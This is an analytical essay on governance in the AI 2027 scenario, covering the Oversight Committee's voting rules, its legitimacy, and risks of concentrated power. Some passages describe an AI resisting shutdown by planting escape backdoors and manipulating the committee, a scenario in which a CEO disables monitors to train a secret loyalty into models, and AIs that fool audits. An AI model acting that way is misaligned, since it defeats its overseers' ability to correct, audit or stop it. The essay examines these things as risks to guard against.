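In an online discussion of AI 2027, a reader objected that Agent-4 would have been a participant in the decision, not just its subject. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and both factions presumably ask it for advice. The reader argued that if a slowdown was a serious possibility, doing nothing was risky and Agent-4 had better options. It could have planted a backdoor that would let it escape after a shutdown, let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could deny, or leaked damaging facts about cautious employees and committee members while giving better help to the faction that wanted speed.

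One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection the group had received. He offered several replies:

- Agent-4's abilities may be uneven, so that it is brilliant at AI research and less good at office politics.
- If it can sway the committee, the result is the race ending, so the objection only makes the slowdown ending less likely.
- The committee could decide to lock the memory out of Agent-4's sight and act before it had time to react.
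- Escaping or hacking its way out while people were gathering evidence would have been extremely risky.

The reader doubted that anyone could plan, write and test a memory lock without the system in charge of security finding out. The author answered that none of the suggested moves had come up in the group's exercises, but conceded that the players might have lacked imagination.

The reply about uneven abilities is hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which the leaked story cites evaluations showing off-the-charts powers of persuasion. Agent-4 wouldn't need them anyway. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the race ending would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. A typical lobbyist can sometimes change one vote, and if a tie leaves Agent-4 running, one changed vote would turn a 6–4 defeat into permission to continue.

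It is more honest to concede that the slowdown ending is less likely, and doing so changes little, since AI 2027 already treats that ending as less likely. The concession has larger implications for the committee, because a hearing on whether to trust an AI is only worth holding if the AI can't influence it. OpenBrain would have to ensure that before anyone had proved it was necessary.

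## How the committee commands the AI, and whether it would give up that power

If the committee votes to slow down and the alignment work succeeds, OpenBrain will have AI that obeys people, and someone will have to decide which people it obeys. In the slowdown ending, the Spec is vague about this in November 2027. It seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command, the order of priority in which an AI obeys the people who instruct it. The Oversight Committee rewrites that order to put itself at the top.

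### The merger and the temptation

The committee grows because the President needs help from the heads of the five companies whose AI projects he is closing. They want to keep their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record much less than OpenBrain does. In return for not resisting, they get a place in the combined project. The committee now has five to ten executives from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten officials, including the President, who also oversees the whole leadership structure. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leaders who have thought less about superintelligence bargain badly and end up with titles and privileges that will matter little within months.

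A few of these people fantasise about taking over the world, and each can justify it to himself. An executive can tell himself that he must act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to the White House, and the President can tell himself that nobody elected the CEO. Each can see his own power grab as a defence against the other's, so rules that convincingly restrained both would remove that justification.

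The quietest method would be to train a secret loyalty into an AI, so that it serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. A few executives and security staff could arrange it. In the story nobody tries, because some of those who could do it have a conscience and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. They would also have to deceive the alignment team that is trying to save their lives. Safer-1 would struggle to hide whom it was working for, because people can read its reasoning. That obstacle is temporary. By February 2028, humans can no longer follow Safer-3's reasoning and have to rely on Safer-2 to check it.

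The would-be rulers decide to wait for a better opportunity, and the committee writes its rules in the meantime.

### The committee's four rules

The full committee has to approve changes to the Spec. This should stop a CEO or a President from quietly rewriting it so that the AIs serve him. But "full" could mean that every member has to agree, or only that the committee decides as a body, perhaps by majority vote. AI 2027 doesn't specify which.

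If every member has to agree, any member can block a Spec that favours one faction, but also an amendment that would put Congress above the committee. A unanimity rule protects whatever arrangement exists when the rule starts, and this one starts with the committee in charge. It would also let a single member hold up an urgent safety fix until he got a favour in return. Most officials could lose their veto, because the President can dismiss them before the vote.

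If a majority is enough, the result depends on who holds the seats. The table assumes that everyone votes and that the other officials vote with the President.

| Officials | Executives | Votes for a majority | Executives the President needs | Officials the executives need, if united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

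If the committee had ten officials and five executives, the President could lose two officials' votes and still win. If it had ten of each, he would need one executive's vote, and he could look for an executive with a grudge. The executives ran competing companies until that month, so they are much less likely than the officials to vote together. Under majority rule, the merger probably favours the President, although it was supposed to balance company and government.

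Under a second rule, the AIs put project leaders' orders above those of other people in the project, and orders the committee has formally approved above those of any one leader. This should prevent a single leader from using the AIs against the others. But if an order requires only a majority and a change to the Spec requires unanimity, a majority could get much of what it wanted through orders. For instance, it could tell Safer-3 to plan a campaign against a hostile senator without changing the Spec.

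The ranking also leaves out the law. An early version of the Spec includes "don't break the law" among its vague goals, but AI 2027 doesn't specify whether that goal outranks an order from the committee. It also doesn't settle what happens if the President claims command of military AIs as commander-in-chief. An AI that followed the committee's ranking would have to refuse him, even though the committee's authority comes only from a contract.

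The third rule tells AIs not to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Without it, a CEO whom the AIs must obey could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal, so an AI that only followed the law might do it. This is arguably the committee's most valuable rule, because otherwise someone who controlled the AIs briefly could make that control permanent.

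This arrangement has two weaknesses. The committee can approve a change that makes future AIs loyal to the committee itself, or to a majority of its members. And a rule in the Spec has no effect unless training makes the AI follow it. Safer-1 is still misaligned in November, and OpenBrain doesn't have an aligned model until Safer-2 in January. Until then, OpenBrain has to catch violations by reading Safer-1's thoughts.

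Finally, all committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's interactions with the models. Consumers' conversations are exempt to protect their privacy, but this leaves only a small gap because consumers don't have the strongest models. Sharing the logs should stop a member from getting superintelligent help to plot against the others. It works in the story, where nobody on the committee can get secret advice from Safer-3 when the 2028 campaign begins.

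The members could not check such logs without AI assistants. In February 2028, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 think at 75 times human speed, which is like 30 million people thinking at once. Logs of even a small part of that work would be too long for the members to search themselves. If the assistants run on the same model and that model has a secret loyalty, the assistants will have the same loyalty.

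The logs protect committee members from each other, but Congress, the courts and the press can't read them, so they don't protect the public from the committee. A member who asked Safer-3 how to warn Congress about a plot would also leave a record that the plotters could find.

AI 2027 quotes an old email in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued to Elon Musk and Sam Altman against setting up OpenAI in a way that would let one person become a dictator at will. That is a good test for the committee too. Its rules would stop an ordinary executive from becoming a dictator, but they might not stop a President backed by ten officials.

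### What Forethought would add

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which the research group Forethought published twelve days after AI 2027, examines these dangers in much more detail. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it, and AI 2027 refers readers to it, so it develops the concern raised in the scenario and isn't independent confirmation of it.

The report notes that even dictators need other people, such as soldiers, who can refuse to shoot, and officials, who can resign or leak. AI could remove this check if leaders replaced their staff with AIs loyal only to them, or if someone gave the AIs a secret loyalty. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. These dangers reinforce each other. For example, a CEO whose AIs openly obey him can tell them to build successors that obey him secretly.

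The committee's rules deal with some of this, but exclusive access is how the committee governs:

| What Forethought recommends | What the slowdown ending has |
|---|---|
| Checks between the senior people in a central project | The committee's orders outrank any individual's. |
| AIs that refuse to help insert secret loyalties | They refuse unless the committee approves. |
| Logging and review of how insiders use AI | Committee members and their staff can read the logs. |
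| Independent audits for secret loyalties, with access to training data and code | Outside researchers join OpenBrain, but their job is to find and fix misalignment. |
| Oversight by legislators and courts, and ideally by allies | None of them has a role on the committee. |
| Military AI from several independent projects | The merger leaves one leading American project. |

The merger is the biggest departure from Forethought's advice, which is to avoid centralising AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks. Once one project is far ahead, nobody outside has AI good enough to detect a hidden loyalty in the project's AI. The project can't reliably audit itself either, because the auditing AIs might share the loyalty. A monopoly also has less reason to sell its best models, so fewer people get to use them.

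Forethought accepts that centralisation can reduce racing and improve security, and the President in AI 2027 has a strong reason to centralise because DeepCent is catching up with OpenBrain. But he could have kept one competitor's model running as an independent check. That would be especially useful if the companies were as close in capability as the real ones, whose researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, as *Thoughts on AI 2027* points out. The merger would then close down the only organisations able to audit OpenBrain properly.

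Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralised project prepare response plans for a power grab from within. AI 2027 mentions no such plan, and it would be awkward for the committee to write one, since the plan would have to restrain the committee's own members.

Forethought argues that even imperfect rules are useful. A determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. The plotters in AI 2027 are like this, since they have the motive in November 2027 but decide to wait. A rule that makes the next chance less easy might stop some of them.

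### A CEO who acts before the committee exists

The committee's rules all assume that nobody has already corrupted the AI. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 AI Futures Project piece by Alex Kastner, describes what happens if somebody has.

In this version, OpenBrain's CEO worries in July 2027 that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, so he can ask it about a secret loyalty without involving any engineers. The main obstacle is the monitoring system, which alerts human staff to suspicious activity. In August he gets a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks by telling them he is investigating spies. With some of the monitors off, copies of Agent-3 retrain OpenBrain's models on corrupted data, so that Agent-4 appears to follow the Spec but serves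 the CEO.

The President then creates an Oversight Committee by executive order. It makes the company's decisions by vote, and the CEO loses his special access. Some members consider grabbing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The President merges the competing companies into OpenBrain, as in AI 2027. The CEOs of those companies are suspicious and get permission to audit OpenBrain's AI with their own, but by then Agent-5 is capable enough to fool or hack the tests. The committee dismisses the remaining complaints as envy. Eventually the CEO rules through a powerless President, and the committee never finds out.

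In this case, the committee makes the CEO's position more secure, because its members believe they share control of the AI and stop looking for another way to get it. Neither the shared logs nor the ban on changing future AIs' goals would have helped, because the AI that had to search the logs and obey the ban would already be working for the CEO.

The AI Futures Project's staff have given personal guesses, ranging from 2% to 20%, of the chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator if humanity avoids an AI takeover. Their guesses are higher if small groups count as well. Someone who accepted the 2–20% range and gave humanity even odds of avoiding an AI takeover would put the overall chance of a CEO becoming dictator at 1–10%.

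In an online discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a commenter argued that even this estimate may be too high. The commenter guessed that if the loyal AI were weaker at politics than Agent-5, its subtle manipulation would raise the CEO's odds by a factor of ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The commenter had little confidence in this guess, since nobody knows how far someone could shift politics by adjusting social media feeds. The CEO could also take power without persuasion, because Agent-5 hides back doors in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons.

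Kastner's story works only if alignment is easy enough to make the AI loyal to the CEO, but checking an AI's goals is hard enough that nobody notices. He admits that these assumptions are in tension. A CEO who can't check the AI's goals can't be sure that it is loyal to him either, and an AI that was only using him would look the same until it turned on him. This uncertainty may be the best deterrent in the scenario, although an ambitious person could easily underestimate the risk.

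The AI Futures Project thinks a CEO takeover is less likely if solving alignment requires a government-coordinated slowdown, because officials would then be watching the company. The slowdown ending is close to this case. In it, OpenBrain also builds Safer-1 from Agent-2's early training, which might remove a loyalty that somebody added later, though it might not, since Agent-4 helps with the work. Slowing down could therefore protect the country from a human plot as well as from a misaligned AI, but neither side makes this argument before the October vote.

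The project calls the extreme consolidation of power in the committee a "less-than-desirable component" of the slowdown ending. It would prefer to have safeguards in place before AIs can conceal their goals, including tamper-proof monitoring of all employees and a ban on unrestricted models for internal use. It expects these measures to be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

### Surrender or seizure

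In an appendix on who rules the future, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the committee's position can't last. After 2028 it can get its way by force but mostly leaves democratic politics alone. By then AI is so cheap that ordinary people should be able to use it to investigate who runs their country. They would discover how much power the committee has and demand that it return that power to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to either give in or use the AIs to subvert democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members.

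This conclusion is partly true by definition. The committee could stop people from finding out by letting them use only AIs that conceal the truth, but Kokotajlo and colleagues count that as subverting democracy too. They pay less attention to the possibility that people find out and don't much mind. In December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi about a similar scenario in which Americans still vote, and choose whichever candidate offers the best handouts. They are content because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. The slowdown ending looks a lot like this in 2029. People live on a generous basic income and know that a tiny circle controls the AIs. The committee could go on like that for a long time without facing a demand it had to answer.

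If the demand does come, the hopeful path begins with the committee's members disagreeing. Some would prefer to see power widely shared, and they could alert the press or Congress if others plotted against democracy. Congress could do little against a committee that all the AIs obeyed. But Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that if the committee is divided, neither side can use the AIs alone, so Congress would have influence. Members who didn't want to defend the undemocratic side in public might then give way. Control could pass to Congress, where more people are likely to care about outsiders, and from there perhaps to the public.

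The weakest premise is that a divided committee can't use the AIs. Under majority rule, an order passed 11–9 is still formally approved, and the AIs would obey it. A split would paralyse the committee only if orders needed unanimity or a large majority, or if the AIs refused orders against Congress. The dissenters would also have to get their warning out before the majority anticipated it, and Congress would have to act quickly, which it seldom does elsewhere in AI 2027.

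Seizing power requires fewer people to behave well than giving it up does. Some powerful people have no moral objection to seizing power, and others may fear that a more open government would use superintelligent investigators to uncover their past crimes. A majority of the committee could purge or overrule members who objected, or win them over with small concessions. The AI could make this unusually easy by finding a plan that is unlikely to fail, perhaps a nonviolent one that keeps the appearance of democracy.

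This path depends on an AI that will help. If OpenBrain had trained Safer-4 to obey the law above everyone, including the committee, a majority would have to change the Spec first. Under a unanimity rule, one member could block that change. Requiring unanimity for both orders and Spec changes makes seizure much harder, but it also lets one member stop the committee from formally giving up its place in the Spec. A better rule would require unanimity for changes that increase the committee's power and only a majority for changes that reduce it.

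Delaying a seizure of power doesn't necessarily make it less likely. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the committee seizes power and a 20% chance that it surrenders it, and that either outcome is permanent. The chance that it eventually seizes power is one in three. Halving both yearly figures delays the outcome but leaves that chance the same. To lower it, someone would have to make surrender easier or seizure harder.

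There may not be much time for that. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Safer-4 could have foreseen these dynamics, so the main power struggle would most likely have happened in 2028. The narrative shows the committee arguing over campaign advice that year, but not the struggle over who rules.

The committee also has less power to give up after 2028. Under the treaty with China, both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1, which must enforce the treaty even if someone later orders it not to or tries to retrain it. If Congress took over in 2030, it could not fully command the AI.

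### One ruler or a divided committee

People outside the committee benefit from having ten or twenty rulers mainly because those rulers don't trust each other. In November 2027, fear of betrayal is one reason no member tries to give the AI a secret loyalty. Each member also has to worry about what happens after a successful coup. Forethought points out that a dictator with a loyal AI workforce could replace even his closest supporters. A member who expects to lose the final struggle would be safer under Congress than under the winner. This is a stronger reason than idealism to expect the committee to give up power, because it applies to selfish members too.

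A larger group is also more likely to contain someone who would expose a plot. If each member independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 65% with ten members and 88% with twenty. With a single ruler, there may be nobody to expose him. But if the President and the CEOs choose members for their loyalty, a committee of twenty might offer little more protection than a committee of two.

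The case against relying on suspicion is that the members have a common interest in staying in charge. They can divide the benefits among themselves, and ten people can strike a bargain much more easily than millions can. The shared logs would help them keep that bargain, because members who can see each other's dealings with the AI can agree to exclude everyone else with less fear of betrayal. Cartels are similarly more stable when each company can see what the others charge, because they can quickly spot cheating.

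Kastner notes that a group of plotters can corrupt more parts of a company than a lone CEO can, and that recruiting people into the plot leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. But Kastner also notes that powerful AI reduces the need for human allies, and that many of today's prominent authoritarian regimes look more like the work of one person than of a small group. That pattern suggests a committee might be only a stage on the way to one ruler, especially if one member can dismiss many of the others.

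A divided committee still seems safer than a single ruler, since it leaves some chance that power will spread. The advantage is small if the President controls most of the votes, and it shrinks further as members get used to sharing the rewards.

Kokotajlo no longer wants to depend on insiders watching each other. In July 2026, he said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that spreading AI among several companies and countries would not be enough, because "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" could still form an oligarchy. Letting the government inspect the companies only shifts the risk to the government, since a President could secretly order that the AIs be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. He wants companies to publish how they train their AIs so that outsiders can look for such loyalties.

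He doesn't think this would be enough to stop a President determined to become a dictator. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a discussion of the AI Futures Project's later plan, someone who helped write the plan also conceded that the United States and China could begin it and then switch to a more authoritarian version. Kokotajlo would add honest AI advisers for voters, limits on AI persuasion and a dividend that spreads money more widely. These would give people outside the government a better chance of noticing that they were losing power while they could still act.

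## Whom the committee represents

People outside the committee have almost no say in its decisions, even though they affect everyone on Earth. The table covers the slowdown ending, the only one in which the committee's AI obeys it.

| Group | Seat? | Influence on the committee |
|---|---|---|
| President and other officials | Yes | They vote, and the President oversees the whole leadership structure. |
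| Executives of OpenBrain and the merged companies | Yes | They vote. |
| OpenBrain's staff | No | Researchers brief the members, and employee protests save the CEO's job. |
| Opposition party | No | A few members support its candidate. |
| Congress | No | It can issue subpoenas and pass laws, and the members worry about its reaction. |
| Courts | No | The members worry about their reaction too. |
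| American voters | No | They elect a new President in November 2028. |
| Allied governments | No | They can protest and hold summits. |
| Everyone else | No | None, except that China can bargain with the United States. |

Among people without a seat, OpenBrain's employees have the most influence over who sits on the committee. Their protests keep the CEO in his job, and therefore on the committee, in the month it is created. American voters can change the membership because the President is a member, but not until November 2028.

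The allies are in a much weaker position. In October 2027, they find out that the United States has been placating them with brief looks at obsolete models. By February 2028, some European leaders want their own AI project but cannot build one. AI 2027 describes the Middle East, Africa and South America watching uneasily as they become irrelevant.

### Who counts as "everyone"

In March 2028, the committee's members ask whether they could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests equally, and they use Safer-3 to explore the question. They can't agree on who "everyone" is. It could mean all humans, only Americans, or a weighted compromise between these views in which each member's opinion counts equally.

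The compromise treats the members equally but could treat everyone else very unequally. Suppose twelve of twenty members want to count only Americans, and eight want to count all humans. Americans make up about 4% of humanity. If the Spec weighted the two views at 60% and 40%, each American would count for nearly 40 times as much as each foreigner.

The members mostly avoid the question because they have more urgent things to do, but the AI has to act on some answer in the meantime. When Safer-4 negotiates with its Chinese counterpart that July, it expects one day to fill the universe with colonies of "Americans and their allies". The two AIs then divide the resources of space. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, and the United States accepts the treaty. The narrower meaning of "everyone" seems to prevail without a committee vote.

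People in other countries still benefit. Foreign aid and a basic income end poverty in the developing world by about 2029, but the recipients have no way to object if the committee changes its mind.

### Equal help for both parties

Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee's members support different candidates in the 2028 election. Some members argue that the government should be able to ask Safer-3 which policies people want, since that would help the public as well as the government. Others point out that the same argument applies to the government's opponents. The committee gives both major parties the same access. Some members support this on principle, but there is also an implicit threat that somebody will blow the whistle if the committee picks the winner.

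By September, the people in power have made a real concession by letting both candidates use the AI. Either candidate can have it write speeches. If the President gets advice on handling a crisis, the opposition candidate gets the same advice and can try to stop him from taking credit for the AI's ideas.

Equal advice still favors the party in power, because only the government can act on it. The administration can sign a peace treaty with China that the opposition candidate can only propose. The Vice President trails badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily. The public version of Safer-4 also has secret instructions to make people feel better about AI, which probably helps the party that has been promoting AI. The rule also leaves out independents and smaller parties. Even within the major parties, somebody has to decide which candidates get help in March, before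 either party has chosen its nominee.

A bigger weakness is that the election's fairness depends on the committee's goodwill. The President and several of his allies are members, while the opposition candidate has few supporters on the committee. The election stays mostly fair because enough members vote to keep it that way, and they could vote differently next time.

### "Congress would be much too slow"

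When voters ask who controls the AIs, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control them instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow while things are changing so fast. This answer satisfies most of the public.

His answer is reasonable for daily decisions. Safer-4 thinks at 40 times human speed, and 535 legislators can't approve every order it receives. But Congress could decide who sits on the committee, which orders the committee may never give and when its powers expire. By September 2028, Congress has had eleven months to do this. The argument for hurrying is getting weaker because the United States and China have already agreed on a treaty and begun replacing their chips.

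Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a President who sends troops into hostilities must generally begin to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. A similar law could let the committee act at once but end its powers unless Congress renewed them. Presidents of both parties have found ways around the 1973 law, so the AI's Spec would need to include the deadline too. Otherwise, the committee could keep giving orders after its authority had expired.

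The opposition candidate's proposal has a legal problem if members of Congress would command the AI themselves. In 1991, the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions by Washington's airport authority. The Court held that Congress can't pass a law and then use its own members to carry it out. Congress could therefore write the rules for the committee, but its members probably couldn't hold voting seats.

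Congress might also hear mostly from the same companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. If Congress wrote its rules after hearings like these, the executives could lose their seats on the committee and still keep much of their influence. However, they would have to persuade legislators from both parties, whom voters can remove, rather than vote on decisions themselves as they do on the committee.

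### Five tests of legitimacy

A body can be good at making decisions without having any right to make them. Political philosophers call the right to decide legitimacy, and they disagree about what confers it. These five tests cover most of the disagreement:

- **Authorisation:** the people subject to the body gave it this power through a procedure they accept.
- **Accountability and removal:** somebody can see what the members do, make them justify it, and punish or dismiss them.
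- **Inclusion:** people affected by the decisions have a say in them, at least through a representative.
- **Good results:** people are better off under the body than they would be without it.
- **Freedom from arbitrary power:** people can challenge and stop the body's decisions, so they don't have to rely on its kindness.

The last test comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On his view, a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

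The officials and the executives do differently on these tests:

| Test | Officials | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Weak: voters chose the President, who presumably chose the others | None from the public |
| Accountability and removal | Some: the President can dismiss most of them, and Congress can question or impeach them | Little: company boards might dismiss them, but the public can't |
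| Inclusion | Americans, through the President | Investors and, to some extent, employees |
| Good results | Unclear, because they decide jointly with the executives | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Freedom from arbitrary power | Fail | Fail |

#### Authorisation

The best defence of the officials on the committee is that they have the backing of an elected President. Voters can't foresee every crisis, so they choose someone to deal with whatever comes up. Nobody voted on the atomic bomb before Truman used it, and most people still accept that the decision was his to make.

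But the voters who elected this President in 2024 chose someone whom Congress and the courts could restrain, and sharing command of a superintelligence might make those restraints useless. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo similarly argues that a President can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. Electing a President to command nuclear weapons doesn't obviously authorise him to command a superintelligence.

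In November 2028, voters elect the Vice President over a candidate who asks for congressional control. A defender could argue that voters thereby approve the arrangement, and the argument would be strong if they knew what they were approving. But the Vice President describes the members as national security experts and technocrats, and about half of them may be technology executives.

The executives can't use this defence at all, because investors and boards chose them to run companies. Those from the merged companies got their seats in return for not resisting the merger. That explains why the President would want them there, but it gives the public no reason to obey them. If the executives stayed on as advisers without votes, the committee would keep their expertise, and the members with the least authority to vote would no longer do so.

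#### Accountability and inclusion

The President can dismiss most of the officials, so they answer mainly to him. He answers to Congress and the voters, but he can't run for a third term, and removing him by impeachment takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Voters can punish his party in 2028, as long as the committee keeps the election fair. The executives face even less pressure. AI 2027 doesn't specify how anyone could remove them from the committee, and if a company's board fired one for harming the public, it would be acting for its shareholders.

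Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* offers a stricter standard, based on the body that reviews Meta's decisions about content. It argues that overseers should be independent of the company and come from many regions and cultures, because AI affects people across borders. The committee in AI 2027, which the article doesn't discuss, fails this standard. Many of its members run the company they oversee, and every known member is an executive of an American company or an American official.

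By 2030 in the slowdown ending, it is hard to justify leaving most of humanity unrepresented. No national government gives foreigners a vote, and a strict rule that everyone affected must have a say would give Canadians a vote on American interest rates. But foreigners usually have governments of their own that can protect them, and by 2030 those governments belong to a world government under obvious American control.

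#### Good results

Judged only by results, the committee in the slowdown ending does very well, since humanity survives and most people live much better than they did in 2025. But in the race ending, a committee created in the same way votes for the course that leads to nearly everyone's death. The good results therefore justify one decision, not the practice of leaving such decisions to ten people. AI 2027 also doesn't reveal how each member voted, so the good results can't be credited to either the officials or the executives.

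People living through these events would find the results even harder to judge. In 2029, both endings have cures for most diseases, generous incomes and peace with China. Someone judging the committee by its record would approve of it in both, but in the race ending they would turn out to be wrong by mid-2030.

#### Freedom from arbitrary power

Several decision-makers are probably safer than one CEO, because they can restrain each other. That restraint helps people outside the committee only if the members disagree about something outsiders care about. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay about concentrated power in general, explains why having several decision-makers may not be enough. People usually behave decently because many of them have similar amounts of power and depend on one another. Someone with vastly more power than everyone else escapes that pressure, and a group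 might too.

The election decision is some evidence that outside pressure still influences the committee, since the members worry about how the public will react. But this pressure works because they don't yet want an open conflict. If they stopped caring about public opinion, outsiders would have no reliable way to overrule them, and under Pettit's test this vulnerability is already a loss of freedom. A committee of twenty fails the test, though less dangerously than a committee of one would.

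### Lewis's Conditioners

Very little published criticism addresses the committee itself. One exception, the blog post *The AI Race We're Not Prepared to Lose Or Win (2025)*, calls the committee the logical endpoint of the current trajectory and objects that society is about to hand over unprecedented power "without any serious democratic deliberation about the terms". The objection is sound, but "logical endpoint" is too strong, since the real administration has so far found other ways to influence AI companies.

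AI 2027 makes a harsher comparison in a footnote to the race ending. It borrows "Conditioners", C. S. Lewis's term in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) for people who can "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". AI 2027 applies the term to Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending and to the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Parents and teachers have always shaped the next generation, but children could resist, and the adults were passing on a morality they thought applied to themselves too. The Conditioners would have techniques too effective to resist. They would also regard morality as something they could manufacture, so they would have only their own impulses to follow in deciding what to make.

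The comparison fits the Spec well because a few people choose the values of an AI that will advise nearly everyone, and later generations will grow up with its advice. Some of the decisions ahead would be hard to undo, such as who owns the resources of space, what rights digital minds have, and whether parents may use AI to ensure their children never lose their faith.

The comparison with Lewis's Conditioners fits the members themselves less well. It works better as a warning about what the committee could do than as a description of what it has done. Some members still have moral principles, which help to keep the election fair. After 2028 the government also lets most people choose their own way of life, and the AI adviser on their phones tries to answer honestly except on certain topics. Unlike the Conditioners, who have finished their work, the committee could still give up its power.

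Kokotajlo repeated this worry in September 2025, telling the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that even if developers could give AIs exactly the values they wanted, perhaps one to 100 people would choose those values, which he called "terrifying". His co-author Thomas Larsen has argued that making control of AI more democratic is in everyone's interest except that of the few at the top, according to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* raises the same concern about any small group that chooses the goals of superintelligent AI. These arguments are about concentrated power in general, but they apply to the committee because it is such a group.

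### Whether better rules could make it legitimate

Many of these defects look repairable. Congress could authorise the committee, voters could elect some of its members, and allies could have seats. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that some defects would remain no matter how well people designed the institution. Rost is writing about an AI with limited authority to govern people, not a human committee that uses an AI.

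According to Rost, theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can then follow the reasons they are given, judge their rulers' record and notice abuses. Rost finds that a superintelligent governor fails four of six requirements. Better design might fix two of those failures, by limiting what the AI may decide and by making the arrangement withstand stress. The other two need new political theory, because citizens couldn't understand the AI's reasons and would permanently depend on something far more capable than they are.

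This argument doesn't apply directly to the committee. Its members have ordinary human minds and could explain many of their decisions, such as giving both parties the same campaign help, in terms that voters understand. They are far more powerful than everyone else because they control Safer-4, and they could share that control.

In her interview with Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar supports giving several branches of government the best AI systems. The 2028 campaign shows how that could help, since the opposition candidate can use the same advice the President received to challenge his handling of a crisis. Congress could use the AI to write laws faster, and courts could use it to examine the committee's orders. Access would have to be a legal right; otherwise the committee could withdraw it as soon as someone used it effectively.

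Rost's argument is stronger against the AI itself. From April 2028, OpenBrain's human researchers can't keep up with Safer-4. If the committee, Congress and the courts all rely on it, a hidden flaw could mislead all three at once. Rost similarly argues that normally independent safeguards begin to fail together because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the AI. Congress and the courts would need separately developed AIs, which the merger makes harder to get.

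Even here, Rost may conclude too quickly that the problem needs new theory. Pettit's test concerns control rather than intelligence. A patient can refuse surgery without understanding it, and a civilian government can command an army that could easily defeat it. If people could reliably correct Safer-4 or shut it down, it might be far more intelligent than they are without dominating them. Nobody in the story can be sure of that because they have no way to verify the AI's behaviour, which is at least partly a technical problem.

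Rost also treats failure on any one of the six requirements as enough to rule a proposal out, while acknowledging that existing institutions don't satisfy all of them perfectly. Many central banks and courts would struggle to meet that standard too. It makes more sense to ask how badly the committee fails and whether anyone could correct it. Better rules could greatly improve its authorisation, accountability and inclusion, but they could reduce its arbitrary power only while the AI obeys them.

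### What the public wants

Americans don't much trust either half of the committee, the technology companies or the government, to handle AI. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, cites 2024 polling in which most American adults had little or no confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly. In a Pew Research Center survey that August, 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. But Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of Americans favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

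None of these polls included a question about who should command a superintelligence, and all of them came before the events of 2026. They still count against the Vice President's suggestion that people should be content to leave the AI to experts, but they don't clearly support his opponent. Congress is even less popular than the companies, with only about 10% of Americans having much confidence in it in Gallup's 2025 survey of confidence in institutions. It would be useful to ask people to choose between the President, Congress, a mixed committee, an international body and a direct vote, and to explain what each could order the AI to do.

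Kokotajlo favours letting everyone vote on the values that powerful AIs must have. He told Rodriguez that having a few powerful AIs would be less dangerous with such a vote. He expects it to produce rules such as rights for all humans and a share of the profits for each person. This would answer the committee's question about who "everyone" is. But somebody would have to run the vote in countries without free elections, and a majority could vote to mistreat a minority unless some rights couldn't be voted away.

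AI companies have experimented with public input on a much smaller scale. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of gathering people's views on how AI should behave. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to write a set of rules based on answers from a representative sample of Americans. The Odyssean Institute criticises both efforts because the companies kept the power to decide. Some of the public's suggestions, such as "AI should be more convenient", were also too vague to be much use, and the institute blames the organisers for not giving participants enough background.

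In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is the right answer. He argues that it takes a lot of resources and that it would be better to make existing government bodies more democratic. For the Oversight Committee, this would mean public appointments, published reasons and a right of appeal. These would be quicker to arrange than a vote of eight billion people, but they would still leave foreigners out. A wide vote makes more sense for the few questions that affect everyone and rarely change, such as whose interests the Spec should serve, while a small body that answers to Congress could handle urgent decisions.

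## What is kept secret, and from whom

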